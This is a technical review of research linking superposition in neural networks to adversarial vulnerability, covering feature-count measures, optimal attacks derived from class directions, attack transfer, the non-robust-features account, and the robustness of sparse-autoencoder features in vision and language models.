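Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the known weights.

Adversarial training didn't always lower this count. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes, it raised the count by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, the count fell by up to 60%. Larger networks tended to gain features, and smaller ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew to as much as four times the original. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has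 spare capacity and forces out existing features when it doesn't.

They say the results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. But F measures how many features share the activation, not how much their directions overlap. If F rises from 100 to 400 in a layer of 512 neurons, the features can all still be at right angles to each other. The results do show that robustness doesn't require fewer features, as measured by F, which undermines Gorton and Lewis's more general claim. Shi and colleagues consider both studies and judge that how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally is still unresolved.

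### Predicting the attack from the class directions

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by studying the final layer, where each class has a known direction, its weight vector w_c. They began with an artificial task in which each input contains several numbers that count as evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input into m hidden units, h = W_e x, and computes the logits from h. Because the label follows from a rule, they could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct label stayed the same.

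For this network, one can calculate the best attack exactly. A change δ to the input moves the hidden units by W_e δ, so the gap between the target class t and the original class s changes by

(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the gain is at most ε‖g‖ under an L2 budget of ε. It reaches that limit only if δ points in the same direction as g. The best attack is therefore

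δ* = ε g / ‖g‖

and it changes input i in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is that input's direction in the hidden layer.

An attack can change the evidence for classes that are neither its source nor its target. Suppose the directions for three classes are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, −1)/√2, and that the network writes and reads each class along the same direction. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker uses w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 1 and −1.41, so the evidence for class 3 changes the most. If w₃ were (1, 1)/√2 instead, its dot product with the attack would be 0 and the evidence for class 3 would not change.

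PGD found attacks close to δ*, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 hidden units, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about 0. PGD's close agreement is to be expected, because the network is linear and its margins have the same gradient everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient should end up close to the best direction. Square Attack is a harder test because it uses no gradients, and its attacks still had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

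Stevinson and colleagues also used the geometry to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a hidden layer together doesn't change their dot products, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks with the same arrangement of directions should therefore be vulnerable to the same inputs. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes around a circle tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

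When the networks had as many hidden units as classes, they learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of the 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table shows how robust accuracy changes as the number of classes grows relative to the number of hidden units.

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
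| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per unit, the errors presumably include ordinary mistakes and attacks that changed the correct label, which don't count as adversarial examples here. Moving right along a row also adds classes, which makes the task harder, but this can't explain the whole fall in accuracy. The network kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes in five units, but 11.1% with only eight classes in two units.

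### The same test in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits. For each successful attack they made two lists with one number per class. One gives how strongly the change to the pixels pushes that class's logit, as estimated from gradients. The other gives the overlap w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends only on the final layer's weights. They left out the source and target classes, whose values follow from the attack's aim, and correlated the rest. The results for CIFAR-10, with PGD at ε = 2/255, were as follows:

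| Bottleneck width | Correlation | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation is high when the classes overlap a lot and low when they don't, as the theory predicts. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50 and on three other datasets. It also appeared without a bottleneck when training used a heavier penalty on large weights. With that penalty, the activations varied in 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

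Part of the trend may come from the number of dimensions alone. Any successful attack has to move the hidden units in a direction that favours the target over the source. In a layer of two units, that movement can differ from w_t − w_s in only one other dimension, while in a layer of ten it can differ in nine, so high correlations are easier to get in narrow layers. Random movements that also favour the target would provide a baseline.

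The accuracy under PGD is a bigger problem for the idea that superposition is the main cause. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 cut the average overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and fell from 20% to 15% as a share of clean accuracy. Accuracy on corrupted images followed clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed nearly flat. Stevinson and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that a narrow layer doesn't hurt robustness just by lowering the network's capacity. But removing most of the overlap between classes also left the classifiers about as easy to fool. Features in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control, may still interfere.

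Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The artificial task supports the sufficiency claim well. In real classifiers, interference at the final layer seems to affect which attack succeeds more than whether any attack succeeds.

### Non-robust features as a rival explanation

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can alter. Classifiers learn these "non-robust features" because they are useful, and an attacker can then manipulate them. This explanation traces the vulnerability to the data. The superposition account traces it to how the network stores what it has learned, so a feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how much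 it overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment fits both accounts. They attacked images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a network on them. The network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, which suggests that the attacks had added patterns that really belong to the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that an attack activates an interfering mixture of useful features, and that a network trained on such mixtures still learns something useful from them.

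If non-robust features cause adversarial vulnerability, a wider network trained on the same kind of data should still be vulnerable, because the fragile patterns are still useful. If superposition is the cause, enough width should remove the vulnerability. On the artificial task, attacks disappeared once each class had its own dimension. This favours superposition, but the task was designed so that every input is real evidence for its class, with no fragile patterns to learn. The vision transformers were trained on real photographs, and their robustness hardly changed with the width of the bottleneck. This fits non-robust features better, at least for the final layer.

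Transfer between networks provides another test. Attacks that exploit patterns in the data should transfer between any two networks that have learned those patterns, while attacks that exploit interference should transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly. The 5% transfer rate on independent inputs supports the interference explanation, because the networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data. Applying this test to real classifiers would require finding networks that rely on the same patterns but arrange them differently, which is much harder.

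Both explanations could also be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features have to share its neurons. In the paper's toy networks, the features that training dropped had more interference on average than those it kept, and the remaining features tended to form opposite pairs. If this is right, superposition falls as a by-product of adversarial training, and Gorton and Lewis's finding that adversarial training reduces superposition would not be evidence that superposition caused the vulnerability.

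### Why single-neuron measurements can miss an attack

Whichever explanation is right, spreading a feature over many neurons makes diagnosis harder. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and represents "dog" by a direction in which every neuron has the same weight, 1/√512, or about 0.044. An attack that raises the reading for "dog" by 1 needs to change each neuron's activation by only 0.044. Activation sensitivity is then 0.044 for every neuron, so ranking the neurons by sensitivity doesn't single any out.

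If random noise instead moves each neuron up or down by the same 0.044, activation sensitivity is still 0.044 for every neuron. But the reading for "dog" typically changes by only about 0.044, because most of the changes cancel. The attack has 23 times the effect of the noise, but measuring only the size of each neuron's change would not reveal the difference.

Restoring the 51 most sensitive of the 512 neurons to their clean values wouldn't help much either, since it would lower the reading by only 10%. Spreading a feature across many neurons may also contribute to the redundancy seen in ablation experiments.

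The example is extreme, since real feature directions usually give some neurons far more weight than others. Network Dissection also found that AlexNet's neurons match human concepts much more often than random mixtures of those neurons do. But the example shows that a feature can change a lot even when every neuron has low sensitivity. Detecting such a change requires measuring along the feature's direction. In the last hidden layer, the weights give the directions between classes. In earlier layers, a researcher can train a linear probe for a named concept or use a sparse autoencoder to look for directions without naming them first.

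### Whether sparse autoencoders provide a better unit

Sparse autoencoders are useful for this purpose only if their features reflect what an attack does to the classifier. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in a preliminary experiment on a CLIP vision transformer, using autoencoders with 49,152 features for layers of 768 neurons. They selected images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction:

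| Images | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| With random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The model still misclassified nearly all of the attacked images after reconstruction, so the autoencoder's features must carry most of the change that causes the error. The features are less faithful in layer 11, where reconstruction also makes the model misclassify 14% of the clean images.

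Attacks also activate more of these features. In the deepest stage of Gorton and Lewis's standard or robustly trained classifiers, an average of 126 features were active on clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. They interpret the rise as a sign that PGD exploits interference. But an autoencoder trained on clean images may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activations. Gorton and Lewis didn't test random changes of the same size, which would help separate the two explanations.

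The evidence from text is more discouraging. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders for three language models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and Llama-3-8B. Their texts included short AG News items and sentences from SST2, a set of film reviews with positive and negative labels. They let a gradient-guided search replace or add a single token and compared the most active features before and after. If k is the number of features in each set, the overlap is

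(number of features in both sets) / k

In the main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, a single token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20–30%. When the search was instead set up to match an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. It could also switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted.

The attacks had little effect on linear probes trained on the same models' activations. Li and colleagues trained each probe to detect one broad property of a dataset, such as whether a news item was about business. The share of texts in which the probe missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the attacks, and it didn't rise at all in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the autoencoders are fragile while the underlying model is stable.

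That comparison somewhat favors the probe. The probe gives one yes-or-no answer about a broad topic, which can stay the same while many details change. The overlap score depends on a whole set of features, and a feature can drop out of the set after a small change in its rank. The attacks also targeted the autoencoder's features, not the probe. Most of the texts had only 5 to 30 tokens, so a new token could add real content that the features should reflect. A better comparison would be to train the same probe on the autoencoder's features, or to attack the original probe directly.

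Synonyms are a cleaner test because they should barely change the meaning. Li and colleagues used another language model to produce 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. But none of the strongest features they tracked switched off, and none of the weakest switched on, so the instability seems to be mainly among features of intermediate strength. A description based on the few strongest features may still hold after an ordinary rewording, though the deliberate attacks could switch these off too.

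An autoencoder's features also depend on how it was trained. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that split one feature into several, merge separate features, or find different features when retrained from a new random start. They also cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the features an autoencoder has found. One could test this by restoring individual features to their clean values during an attack, doing the same with single neurons and with random directions, and comparing how often the correct prediction returns.
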